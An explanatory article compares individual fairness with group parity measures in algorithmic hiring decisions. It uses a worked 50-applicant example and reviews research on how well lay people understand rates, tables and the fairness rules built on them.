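# Why lay people may find individual fairness easier to judge than group parity

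## The two kinds of fairness question and a worked example

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job or give a loan, are just, and how to measure this. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, which *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) sorts into two broad families. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the relevant respects be treated similarly. Group parity requires that some rate, such as the share hired, be equal across groups, such as men and women.

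Data scientists usually choose the fairness measure and interpret the result. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* that the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that personnel staff and job seekers, who are best placed to say which biases matter in hiring, usually lack the training to interpret the measures. An employer or a researcher can ask these people about individual fairness ("Did the system treat these two similar applicants alike?") or about group parity ("Does the system hire men and women at the same rate?"). A person without statistical training would plausibly find the first question easier. Whether that is true depends on what a person must do to answer each question, and on what "easier" means.

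### Fifty applicants

An invented firm receives 50 applications, 40 from men and 10 from women, and hires 19 people.

| | Applicants | Hired | Rejected | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Unqualified men | 20 | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| All men | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Qualified women | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Unqualified women | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| All women | 10 | 3 | 7 | 30% |

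"Qualified" here means that the person would do the job well or, in lending, that the borrower would repay. The table treats this as known, which makes the arithmetic possible. A real employer has to guess, and learns little afterwards about the people it turned away.

### Individual fairness and its relatives

The standard formula comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*:

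D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them for the task, with 0 meaning no relevant difference. M(x) stands for the chances the system gives to x, say a 70% chance of a job and a 30% chance of rejection, and D is the distance between two people's chances. The formula requires the distance between two people's chances to be at most the distance between the people. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) notes that when only two outcomes are possible, D is the difference between the two people's probabilities of a given outcome. If the distance between two applicants is 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of the job, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. The formula limits how differently a firm may treat two people but never requires it to treat them differently, so a firm that gave every applicant the same chance would satisfy it.

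The formula compares applicants' chances of being hired, but an onlooker usually sees only the results. Suppose being qualified is all that matters for this job, so the 24 qualified applicants are all at distance zero from one another. The firm hired 18 of them and rejected 6. If it drew lots, giving each a 75% chance, the formula holds even though six were rejected. If it took the names in alphabetical order, the formula fails, because some applicants had a chance of 1 and others a chance of 0. The table is identical in both cases. So a person who finds that the man in a like-for-like pair (two people from different groups with the same relevant qualifications) was hired and the woman was rejected has seen a difference in results, and has to infer a difference in chances.

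Someone must also supply the similarity measure d. Dwork and colleagues call access to it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Zemel, Wu and colleagues object in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) that this partly replaces the problem of making fair decisions with the problem of defining a fair distance. A lay person comparing two CVs faces the same difficulty when deciding whether two qualified applicants are still similar if one has been out of work for two years. There are also philosophical objections to individual fairness. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), Fleisher grants that similar treatment is an intuitive principle but argues that it cannot serve as the definition of fairness. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019)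 presents the argument that individual measures, like group ones, fail to treat people truly as individuals.

Counterfactual fairness replaces the second person with an imagined version of the first. It is the requirement that a person's outcome would be the same had they belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it as

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

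where Ŷ is the decision, A the person's group, X everything else on record, and the arrow means "had the person's group been". Both sides describe the same person, with the same recorded facts. The catch is that a change of group may bring other changes with it. In one of their examples an insurer charges more for red cars, because aggressive drivers tend to like them, while members of one race also tend to buy red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. To ask what a member of that race would have paid as a member of another, one has to change the likely colour of the car too. That takes a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what, and the table of fifty applicants contains none. Kusner and colleagues stress that their test is therefore substantially different from a comparison of two real people who match on paper.

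The consistency score turns individual fairness into a single percentage showing how often people receive the same outcome as those most similar to them. Zemel and colleagues introduced it. With ŷ equal to 1 for a person hired and 0 for a person rejected, it is

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

where n is the number of people and j runs over the k people nearest to person i. (Zemel and colleagues printed the formula without the division by k inside the bars; the version in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, includes it and takes five neighbours unless told otherwise.) A hired applicant four of whose five neighbours also got jobs contributes a discrepancy of 0.2. The score averages these discrepancies over everybody, and Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, pass on a warning from earlier work that the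 averaging can hide individual unfairness. With fifty people, a score of 98% is compatible with one person having fared differently from all five of their neighbours. A reader of the score has no pair of people to look at, only a percentage to interpret, which puts this measure closer to the group family than its name suggests.

### Group parity as equations between rates

A selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the good outcome. The three group measures that matter most here all set selection rates equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave equal opportunity and equalised odds their names and set them against the older idea of demographic parity. With the vertical bar read as "among":

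- Demographic parity: Pr(hired | men) = Pr(hired | women)
- Equal opportunity: Pr(hired | qualified men) = Pr(hired | qualified women)
- Equalised odds: the equal opportunity equation, and also Pr(hired | unqualified men) = Pr(hired | unqualified women)

The invented firm hired 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so demographic parity fails. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, below the 0.8 that *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pivotal threshold under US law. Equal opportunity holds because the firm hired 75% of the qualified men and 75% of the qualified women. Equalised odds fails, but only because the firm hired one unqualified man, which makes the rates 5% for unqualified men and 0% for unqualified women. Hiring one of the six unqualified women as well would have raised their rate straight to 17%, and in groups this small exact equality is often impossible.

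The firm can pass one test and fail another on the same decisions because half of the men are qualified, but only 40% of the women are. Hiring 75% of the qualified applicants in each group means hiring 37.5% of all men and 30% of all women. The firm also hires one unqualified man, which raises the men's rate to 40%. Most of the gap therefore comes from who applied. Dwork and colleagues proved more generally that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity between two groups only when the groups as wholes are close together on the similarity measure.

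A firm can also satisfy demographic parity while treating individuals unfairly. Hardt and colleagues, following Dwork and colleagues, object that parity allows a firm to pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. The firm in this example could hire 16 qualified men and 4 unqualified women. Both selection rates would be 40%, but the firm would have rejected all four qualified women.

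All three equations can be checked with eight counts, the numbers hired and rejected in each of the four rows that separate qualified from unqualified applicants. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because checking them requires no other information about any applicant. Someone judging individual fairness instead needs details about two applicants and a view on which details matter, and can ignore the other 48.

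### Selection rate and composition share

The firm hired 3 of the 10 women who applied, a selection rate of 30%. Those three women make up 16% of the 19 people it hired. This second figure is a composition share, the share of the people selected (or rejected) who belong to a given group.

The women's selection rate (30%) should be compared with the men's (40%), and the women's share of hires (16%) with their share of applicants (20%). When demographic parity holds exactly, the two comparisons agree. If the firm had hired one more woman, both selection rates would be 40%, and women would be 4 of 20 hires, or 20%, matching their share of applicants. When parity fails, the gaps differ in size (here, ten percentage points and four), and mixing the pairs, for example by comparing 16% with 40%, gives a meaningless result.

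The literature states parity both as a composition share and as a selection rate. Dwork and colleagues use the composition share, meaning that the make-up of those who receive an outcome should match the make-up of the population. Hardt and colleagues use the selection rate. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) defines demographic parity by selection rates, but the rule given to participants in its first survey concerned women's share of the job offers. The second survey worded the rules as selection rates. A mathematician can treat the two wordings as one rule, but they are different tasks for a reader who has to work out a percentage from a description.

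### The conjecture, and four meanings of "easier"

The conjecture is that lay people find it easier to judge individual fairness than group parity. Computer scientists have relied on a similar assumption for years. Gillen and colleagues assume a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but could not write down a similarity measure, and *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) still relies on an auditor of that kind, who picks out pairs of similar people with very different assessments. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) assumes that a human judge can consider only a few people at once, and expects "is a closer to b or to c?" to be significantly easier to answer than a request for numerical distances. Small comparisons might suffice because, according to Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, any failure of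 individual fairness should leave finite evidence.

Luo and colleagues take the opposite view in their review of the field. They write that group fairness is "easily comprehensible to policymakers and the public", and that individual fairness is difficult to apply in practice because similarity is hard to define. All of these views are premises, and none comes from an experiment that compared the two questions side by side.

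Such an experiment would have to say what it measured, because "easier" has at least four meanings:

- Comprehension: a person can say what a rule requires and apply it to a new case, as shown by a test and not by the person's own report.
- Accuracy: a person's verdict on a system matches the verdict that the measure gives.
- Effort: the question takes less time, or imposes less cognitive load, which is the amount of information a person must hold and process at once.
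- Preference: people like the question or the rule better, or choose it over another.

A person can judge correctly and easily whether a firm meets a fairness criterion without understanding the criterion. Suppose someone sees that the firm hired 16 men and 3 women and concludes, without considering how many of each applied, that it does not hire men and women at equal rates. The conclusion is correct, but the same reasoning would wrongly fault a firm that hired 16 of 40 men and 4 of 10 women, where both rates are 40%.

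Verheyden and colleagues studied 70 people, half personnel staff and half job seekers, who used a dashboard showing two group measures and two individual ones. Asked to find the most disadvantaged group on an attribute of their choice, 42 of the 70 named it correctly. On a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked, the median score after using it was only 43%. A person's score did not predict whether they had found the group, but time spent on the task did. The researchers attribute this to the dashboard showing the worst-scoring groups at a glance, which lets people point to one without understanding the measure behind it. People who reported a heavier mental load felt that they understood less (a correlation of −0.43), but load had no reliable relation to their actual understanding (−0.17). Preference is not a reliable sign of understanding either, since Saha and colleagues found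 that participants who understood a parity rule poorly tended to object to it less.

The study cannot establish which kind of question is easier, because participants saw all four measures together and the dashboard reported even the individual fairness measures as figures for whole groups. It does show that a correct answer or a feeling of ease is not enough to infer comprehension.

Accuracy on the two questions is also hard to compare. Whether 40% equals 30% is arithmetic, but whether two applicants are similar enough to deserve the same chance depends on the similarity measure d, about which reasonable people may disagree. To mark answers about individual fairness as right or wrong, an experimenter must therefore fix the similarity in advance, typically by telling participants that the two applicants are equally qualified. Participants then skip the hardest part of the judgement, much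 as they skip the division in the group question when a chart prints "40%" and "30%".

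## Why group rates are hard to work out from a list of people

A firm's hiring records usually start as a list. Each row gives one applicant's sex, whether they were qualified and whether the firm hired them, and no single row contains a selection rate. To check demographic parity at the invented firm, someone with its 50 rows has to do six things:

1. Sort the rows by group: 40 men and 10 women.
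2. Count the people hired in each group: 16 men and 3 women.
3. Choose the denominator, the number to divide by: all the applicants in the same group.
4. Divide: 16/40 is 40% and 3/10 is 30%.
5. Compare the two rates.
6. Decide whether a gap of that size matters.

Sorting and counting take more care than skill. To work out the hiring rates in one pass through an unsorted list of 50 people, a reader has to keep four tallies (men hired, men rejected, women hired, women rejected) and add each person to the right one.

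Choosing the denominator is a different problem, because a person who picks the wrong one gets the wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct. Dividing the three women hired by all 19 hires gives their composition share, and dividing by all 50 applicants gives 6%, but neither is a selection rate. Readers cannot tell from a percentage alone which denominator was used. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, objects to statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for this reason.

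The comparison can be a subtraction or a ratio, and the two can lead to different verdicts. Rates of 90% and 80% are ten percentage points apart, as are the firm's rates of 40% and 30%. But the ratio of the first pair is 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold, while the firm's ratio is 0.75, which is below it. People have to decide which comparison to use and how large a gap is too large, since neither can be calculated from the rates.

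Checking equal opportunity adds a first step, which is to set aside the 26 unqualified applicants. All three women hired were qualified, so the count of women hired stays at 3, but the denominator falls from 10 to 4. This raises the women's rate from 30% to 75%, the same as the men's. Someone who removes the unqualified people from the hires but forgets to remove them from the applicants gets 37.5% for men and 30% for women, and wrongly reports a gap. Equalised odds also requires working out each group's hiring rate among the 26 unqualified applicants. Comparing two similar applicants requires no counting or division.

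### How many adults can do the arithmetic

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, tests the numeracy of people aged 16 to 65 about once a decade in its Survey of Adult Skills. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* (2024) gives these averages across the participating member countries:

| Numeracy level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can do |
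|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve single-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 16.3% | Use common fractions and percentages in one or two steps, when the mathematics is explicit |
| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out calculations with several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Solve problems that set several conditions at once or draw on several sources of data |
| 4 and 5 | 13.9% | Devise their own strategies for complex problems and, at Level 5, judge whether data support a claim |

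A quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below, ranging from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. The OECD's 2026 follow-up, *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, lists proportional reasoning and reading tables among the skills of adults at Levels 2 and 3.

Matching a fairness check to one of these levels is a matter of judgement. Going by the descriptions, working out demographic parity from a list is at least a Level 2 task, since it takes several steps and ends in a comparison of proportions. Equal opportunity adds a condition and looks more like Level 3, which more than half of adults do not reach. Comparing rates that someone else has worked out is far easier. Seeing that 40% is more than 30% takes little more than picking the bigger number, which is one of the simple exercises the survey includes for adults with very low skills.

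### Denominator neglect

People who can work out a rate do not always do so. Denominator neglect is the tendency to attend to how many cases there are and overlook how many there could have been. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016) describes a demonstration by the psychologists Denes-Raj and Epstein. A player wins by drawing a black ball from one of two urns, a large one with 8 black balls out of 100 or a small one with 1 black ball out of 10. The small urn gives the better chance, 10% against 8%, yet in one of their experiments a majority preferred an 8-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance.

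Many people avoid this error, and some of those who make it are being careless. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* (2017) tested students and online workers on a choice of this kind. Among participants who passed a separate check that they were reading the instructions, 73% chose the option with the higher probability, compared with 62% of those who failed the check.

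An experiment in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (2012) is closer to the hiring case, because its two groups differed in size. Participants read that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, as did 80 of 800 who did not take it. The death rates are 5% and 10%, so the drug halved the risk, but someone who compares 5 deaths with 80 will think it did far more. Among participants who saw the numbers without a chart, 71% of those with low numeracy overestimated the drug's effect, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy. Judging the invented firm by comparing 16 men hired with 3 women hired is the same mistake.

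### Reading a table of four counts

A table with the people hired and rejected in each group saves the reader the sorting and counting. It still leaves the choice of denominator, the division and the comparison. The best-known test of whether people can manage these comes from Kahan, Dawson and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They told participants about an invented trial of a skin cream and asked whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. One version of the table looked like this:

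| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who did not use it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to look only at the people who used the cream and see that more got better (223) than did not (75). The other is to look only at the people who got better and see that more had used the cream (223) than had not (107). In a second version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of gun bans and crime.

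Of the 1,111 American adult participants, 59% gave the wrong answer. Guessing would have produced 50% wrong answers, which means many people were using a method that misled them. In the skin-cream versions, only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, and the figure reached 75% only among the most numerate tenth.

Suppose a firm hires 16 of 40 men and 5 of 10 women. The women's selection rate is higher, 50% against 40%, but a reader who takes the shortcut of comparing the number of people hired will conclude that the firm favours men. A reader who takes another shortcut and looks only at the women will see 5 hired and 5 rejected, but learn nothing about how the firm treated the men.

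Later studies found similar scores. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the task to 1,000 American adults. With the table, 43% answered correctly, and showing the same data on number lines raised this to 56%. The odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high when the right answer was "increase" as when it was "decrease", although the four numbers were the same in both cases. Some participants therefore probably leaned towards one answer whatever the data showed, which suggests some caution about what the task measures.

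Kahan and colleagues also reported that highly numerate people read the gun table correctly mainly when the answer suited their politics. Yu and Opfer did not reproduce this result, and they cite a 2021 replication with 3,000 participants that also failed to. In an unplanned analysis, however, they found that numeracy helped more when the data agreed with an opinion the participant had stated beforehand. This was true for skin creams as well as guns. Someone who already believes that a firm discriminates might read its hiring figures just as selectively, though neither experiment used hiring data.

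Distrust of whoever presents the figures can also make people read them more carefully. In *Beware of vested interests* (2020), 43% of participants read a table of this kind correctly. Some saw the table with a claim by a chocolate milk lobbyist, and their odds of reading it correctly were more than twice as high when he praised the product as when he argued against it. That part of the study had only 107 participants, and the researchers found no such difference when the speaker was a scientist or represented a health insurer.

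### Confusing a rate with its inverse

"What share of the women did the firm hire?" and "What share of the people hired are women?" sound alike, but the first asks for a share of the women who applied and the second for a share of the people hired, so the answers can suggest opposite biases. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply to a nursing agency, which hires 18 of the women and 5 of the men. The agency hired only 20% of the women and 50% of the men, yet women make up 78% of the people hired, which might look like favouritism towards women.

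Getting from one figure to the other takes Bayes' theorem, a standard rule for reversing a conditional probability. For the women at the invented firm it reads

P(hired | woman) = P(woman | hired) × P(hired) / P(woman)

With the firm's numbers, this is (3/19 × 19/50) / (10/50), or 30%. A reader who knows that women are 16% of the hires also needs to know what share of all applicants the firm hired (38%) and what share of all applicants were women (20%) to work out women's selection rate.

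Psychologists have studied this step mostly with medical tests. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, used a screening test for Down syndrome. Out of every 10,000 pregnant women, 15 are carrying a child with the condition. Of those 15, 12 test positive, as do 799 of the other 9,985. The test therefore picks up 80% of the affected pregnancies, but only 12 of the 811 women who test positive, or 1.5%, are carrying an affected child. Anyone who mistakes the 80% for the chance that a positive result is right overestimates that chance by a factor of more than fifty.

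*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis that found a success rate of about 4% on such problems when the information is given as percentages. One familiar mistake is to ignore the base rate, which is how common the condition is to begin with. In hiring, the matching mistake is to ignore how many women applied.

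These success rates apply to people who know only a group's share of those selected, such as the percentage of women among new recruits reported in a headline, and want to know how the firm treated the women who applied. The rates are weak evidence about people who have the full list or a table of counts, because they can check demographic parity without Bayes' theorem.

### How much natural frequencies help

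The best-studied remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, whole-number counts that are stated with the group they came from, as in "The firm hired 3 of the 10 women who applied." With counts, the Down syndrome problem only requires adding 12 and 799 and seeing that 12 of 811 is a small share. According to Fenwick and colleagues, supporters of natural frequencies argue that people are used to encountering events as counts. Other psychologists think counts help because they show which group is part of which.

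In the 2017 meta-analysis, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%. Fenwick and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 50%. The share of correct answers rose from 7% to 45% among medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), and from 20% to 39% among managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015).

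There is some evidence that natural frequencies reduce effort as well as improve accuracy. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021), the typical correct answer took ten minutes with probabilities and just over four with natural frequencies. But only 6% of answers to the probability version were correct, so the ten-minute figure is based on few cases. People may not notice the benefit. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost nobody solved the problem with percentages and almost 30% did with frequencies, yet participants rated the two versions about equally useful.

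Even with natural frequencies, most people usually fail to solve these problems. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck. Across seven experiments with 4,909 people, Sirota and colleagues found that natural frequencies worked better than probabilities only when the text tied each number clearly to its group. For instance, they replaced "12 of every 15 such women" with a phrase that said in full who the 15 women were. A firm following this advice would write "3 of the 10 women who applied" rather than "3 of 10".

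Natural frequencies help with inverse rates because they preserve the sizes of the groups, but this can make two groups harder to compare. "16 of the 40 men and 3 of the 10 women" has two different denominators, as did the figures that misled so many people about the drug. Using the same denominator for both groups avoids this problem. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 35 studies in which people compared health risks and found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from figures such as "25 in 100" and "5 in 100" than from percentages or from "1 in 4" and "1 in 20".

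That finding applies only to calculation. In one large study in the review, people were better at answering questions about the difference between two risks when they had plain percentages. Benda and colleagues rate most of the other evidence on number formats as weak or insufficient and advise against making readers calculate at all.

### When one hire moves the rate by ten points

Writing the firm's rates as "40 in 100 men and 30 in 100 women" makes them easy to subtract but doesn't show that only ten women applied. Each decision to hire or reject a woman therefore changes the women's rate by ten percentage points, and hiring one more would have closed the gap. Hiring one more man would have raised the men's rate by only 2.5 points. Equal opportunity compares only qualified applicants, and because just four of the women were qualified, each decision about them changes their rate by 25 points.

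To see how much of the gap could be luck, suppose the firm had put all 50 names in a hat and drawn 19. Everyone would then have had the same chance. The probability of drawing exactly k women is

C(10, k) × C(40, 19 − k) / C(50, 19)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. On average such a draw produces 3.8 women. It produces three or fewer 42% of the time, so a gap at least as large as the firm's, and in the same direction, is an ordinary result of a blind lottery.

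The 0.8 threshold is no more reliable with so few people. If the draw selects three women, their rate is 75% of the men's. If it selects five, the rates are 50% for women and 35% for men, so the men fall below the threshold. Only a draw with four women keeps both groups above it. That happens 28% of the time, so the lottery would look biased against one sex in almost three draws out of four.

None of the experiments on reading tables asked participants to allow for chance. Even in the skin-cream task, with 426 patients, chance alone would produce a gap of at least nine percentage points in either direction about one time in twenty. Participants who compared the two rates correctly had still not considered whether the cream made any difference.

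The number of applicants matters more here than skill with percentages. If the invented firm had been ten times larger, with 160 of 400 men and 30 of 100 women hired, the selection rates would still be 40% and 30%. But a blind draw would give women 30 or fewer of the 190 jobs only about 4% of the time.

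## How well people understand parity rules that are explained to them

Someone who can work out that 3 of 10 is 30% may still not understand what demographic parity requires or allows a firm to do. Saha and colleagues tested this understanding in two online surveys of adults. They explained a parity rule in everyday language, gave two worked examples and asked nine questions about what the rule required. The rule stayed on the screen throughout, so the questions tested comprehension rather than memory.

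### Six out of nine, and what guessing would score

The first survey ran in August 2019 with 147 people. Each read about one of three decisions: a teacher giving lollipops for art projects, a manager giving awards to staff, or a manager sending job offers to 10 of 100 applicants. In the hiring version, the rule required women's share of offers to match their share of applicants, so if 30 of the 100 applicants were women, 3 of the 10 offers had to go to women.

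One question asked how many women must get offers if 100 men and 200 women apply and 10 men get offers. The answer is 20. Another asked when the manager could make more offers to women than to men. Four true-or-false questions covered less obvious consequences, such as the fact that the rule does not always let the manager choose only the most qualified applicants. The last three questions showed pictures of six applicants and asked whether the manager's offers obeyed the rule.

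Participants scored an average of 6.2 out of 9, with no reliable difference between the three scenarios. Two questions had four options and seven had two, so someone who guessed every answer would average 2 × ¼ + 7 × ½ = 4. The average participant scored only 2.2 points higher than that, out of a possible 5.

The scores seem to reflect understanding. Saha and colleagues also hid the rule and asked participants to explain it in their own words. Those who explained it correctly averaged 7.7 on the nine questions, while those who explained it wrongly averaged 4.2, about what guessing would give.

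### Four rules compared

In January and February 2020, Saha and colleagues surveyed 349 more people and gave each one of four illustrated hiring rules. They split equal opportunity into two rules. One is about false negatives, the qualified applicants whom a firm turns down, and amounts to equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues defined it. The other is about false positives, the unqualified applicants whom a firm hires, and is really the other half of equalised odds.

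The nine questions measured understanding less reliably this time. Cronbach's alpha measures how far people who get one question right tend to get the others right. It fell from 0.71 in the first survey, which is acceptable by the usual standards, to 0.38. With nine questions, that implies that the average correlation between two questions fell from about 0.21 to about 0.06. Saha and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that fitted worst with the rest, separately for each rule, and scored people on the share of the remaining questions they got right. The average adjusted score was 0.53.

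| Rule | What had to be equal for men and women | Questions kept | Score from guessing | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get offers | 7 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Equal opportunity, false-negative version | Share of qualified applicants who get no offer | 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| "Equal opportunity", false-positive version | Share of unqualified applicants who get offers | 7 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
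| Equalised odds | Both of the previous two shares | 8 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The last column is a rough estimate based on the overall average and the differences between rules that Saha and colleagues reported. It assumes that the four groups of participants were equally large and equally educated. Guessing would give about 0.42 overall, so an average of 0.53 is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

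After adjusting for education, people given the false-negative rule scored 0.11 lower than those given demographic parity. Saha and colleagues conclude that the false-negative rule is harder to understand. Scores for the other two rules did not differ reliably from those for demographic parity by the strict threshold the researchers had set.

The 0.11 gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups' scores are based on different questions. Saha and colleagues kept only four questions for the false-negative rule, and none of the three that asked people to judge a picture. Guessing would also produce a lower average score on those four questions (0.38) than on the seven for demographic parity (0.43), which could account for up to half of the gap. Rescaling the averages so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1 puts equalised odds last instead, though the estimates are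 too rough to support a ranking.

Some of the remaining difficulty may come from the wording of the false-negative rule, which Saha and colleagues described in terms of qualified people who "do not receive" offers. At the invented firm, rejecting 25% of the qualified men and 25% of the qualified women is the same as hiring 75% of each, but the second description is more natural. Several participants wrote that they could not see why a firm would turn down qualified people. Saha and colleagues did not test the positive wording, so their result may reflect the awkward phrasing as much as people's understanding of equal opportunity. However, people did no worse on the equalised odds rule, which contained the same awkward phrasing plus a second condition.

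It is also unclear why people did worse in the second survey than in the first, even on demographic parity. The rule now compared selection rates, but the scenario, the pictures and several of the questions had changed too.

### Who understood the rules, and who liked them

People with a university degree scored 0.14 higher (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.23) than people who had not finished high school, or about one more right answer for every seven questions. Finishing high school without going further made no difference. Only about 7% of participants, some two dozen people, had left school without a diploma, so the comparison group was small. Numeracy might explain part of the effect, but Saha and colleagues did not measure it.

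Some wrong answers came from people who were not applying the rule. Of the 349 participants, 174 said they had used only the rule, and they averaged 0.58. Another 148 said they had mixed it with their own ideas of fairness, and they averaged 0.47. Saha and colleagues argue that this second group used their own ideas because they had not understood the rule. Their evidence is that the group was worse at explaining the rule but no more likely to disagree with it. This matters for any test of fairness rules, because people already have opinions about fairness before a rule is explained to them.

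People who understood a rule better also tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of 9 on understanding it, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. In the second, the correlation between liking the rule and understanding it was −0.11, a real but tiny effect that accounts for about 1% of the variation. One possible reason is that answering the questions made participants aware of the rule's drawbacks. Participants who correctly worked out that demographic parity can require a firm to hire unqualified men were asked their opinion of the rule a few questions later.

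Participants' confidence did not reliably predict how well they understood the rule. In the first survey, people who were more confident that they could apply it tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39). In the second, confidence was unrelated to the score, although the typical participant agreed that they knew how to apply the rule.

### One question about two similar applicants

Neither survey tested an individual fairness rule. *Human Comprehension of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), a short account of the first survey, suggested extending the work to causal definitions such as counterfactual fairness, but the second survey covered only group rules.

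One of the nine questions came close to asking about individual fairness. It described a man and a woman with similar qualifications and asked whether the rule allowed the firm to make an offer to only one of them. All four rules allow this, because a rule about rates does not determine which qualified people a firm must choose.

In the first survey, this was the only question of the nine that did not fit with the others, so people who understood demographic parity well in other respects were not much more likely to answer it correctly. Saha and colleagues dropped it from the demographic parity questions in the second survey. People who answered incorrectly may have read individual fairness into the rule, assuming that any fairness rule must protect a like-for-like pair. The phrasing may also have confused them, since in the first survey the statement began with "Even if" and ended with a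 clarification in brackets. The first explanation would be worth testing on its own.

### Finding the right numbers in a table

Someone who understands a rule still has to find the numbers it refers to. Specialists usually present these in a confusion matrix, a table that sorts a system's predictions by whether they turned out to be right. For a hiring system, the four cells would count the qualified people hired ("true positives"), the unqualified people hired ("false positives"), the qualified people rejected, and the unqualified people rejected. Two such tables, one for men and one for women, contain the eight counts needed to calculate the three parity measures.

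Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied how well lay people understand these tables. They used data from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive", and 54% were unsure which direction to read the table.

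The researchers then randomly assigned 483 American online workers to one of five displays and asked them 11 questions. Replacing the technical terms with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" produced most of the improvement. Putting the same plain labels in a flow chart added a little more, while a bar chart and a tree diagram made no reliable difference to the total score.

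| Average number of correct answers | Finding a count (of 4) | Comparing counts and working out percentages (of 4) | Predicting a new case (of 3) | Total (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with technical terms | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 |
| Table with plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 |

The prediction questions are the closest to a parity check. People had to judge how likely each group's members were to be labelled high risk if they were not going to reoffend, and which group was more likely to suffer this mistake. The equivalent in hiring is to work out how often the firm rejects qualified people from each group and compare the two rates, which is a test of equal opportunity. People got 58% of these questions right with plain labels and 69% with the flow chart, although one of the three questions had only two possible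 answers and was easy to guess. Plain labels helped much more with finding a count, which people did correctly 90% of the time.

Plain labels also raised the table's rating for ease of understanding from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. The flow chart improved people's answers, but they did not find it easier than the plain table, and some said it was unfamiliar. None of the displays reliably changed how long people took.

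*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a later project in which researchers showed people the flow chart and the bar chart together. They added the totals for each category because these were very helpful for comparing two matrices. The totals are the denominators a reader would otherwise have to work out.

Shen and colleagues' experiment shows how much of the difficulty comes from terminology, which a designer can remove, and how much remains without it. Participants were not asked whether COMPAS was fair and did not have to learn a fairness rule, so the experiment does not show whether people would know which of the rates matters for a given rule.

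### Guidance on choosing a measure

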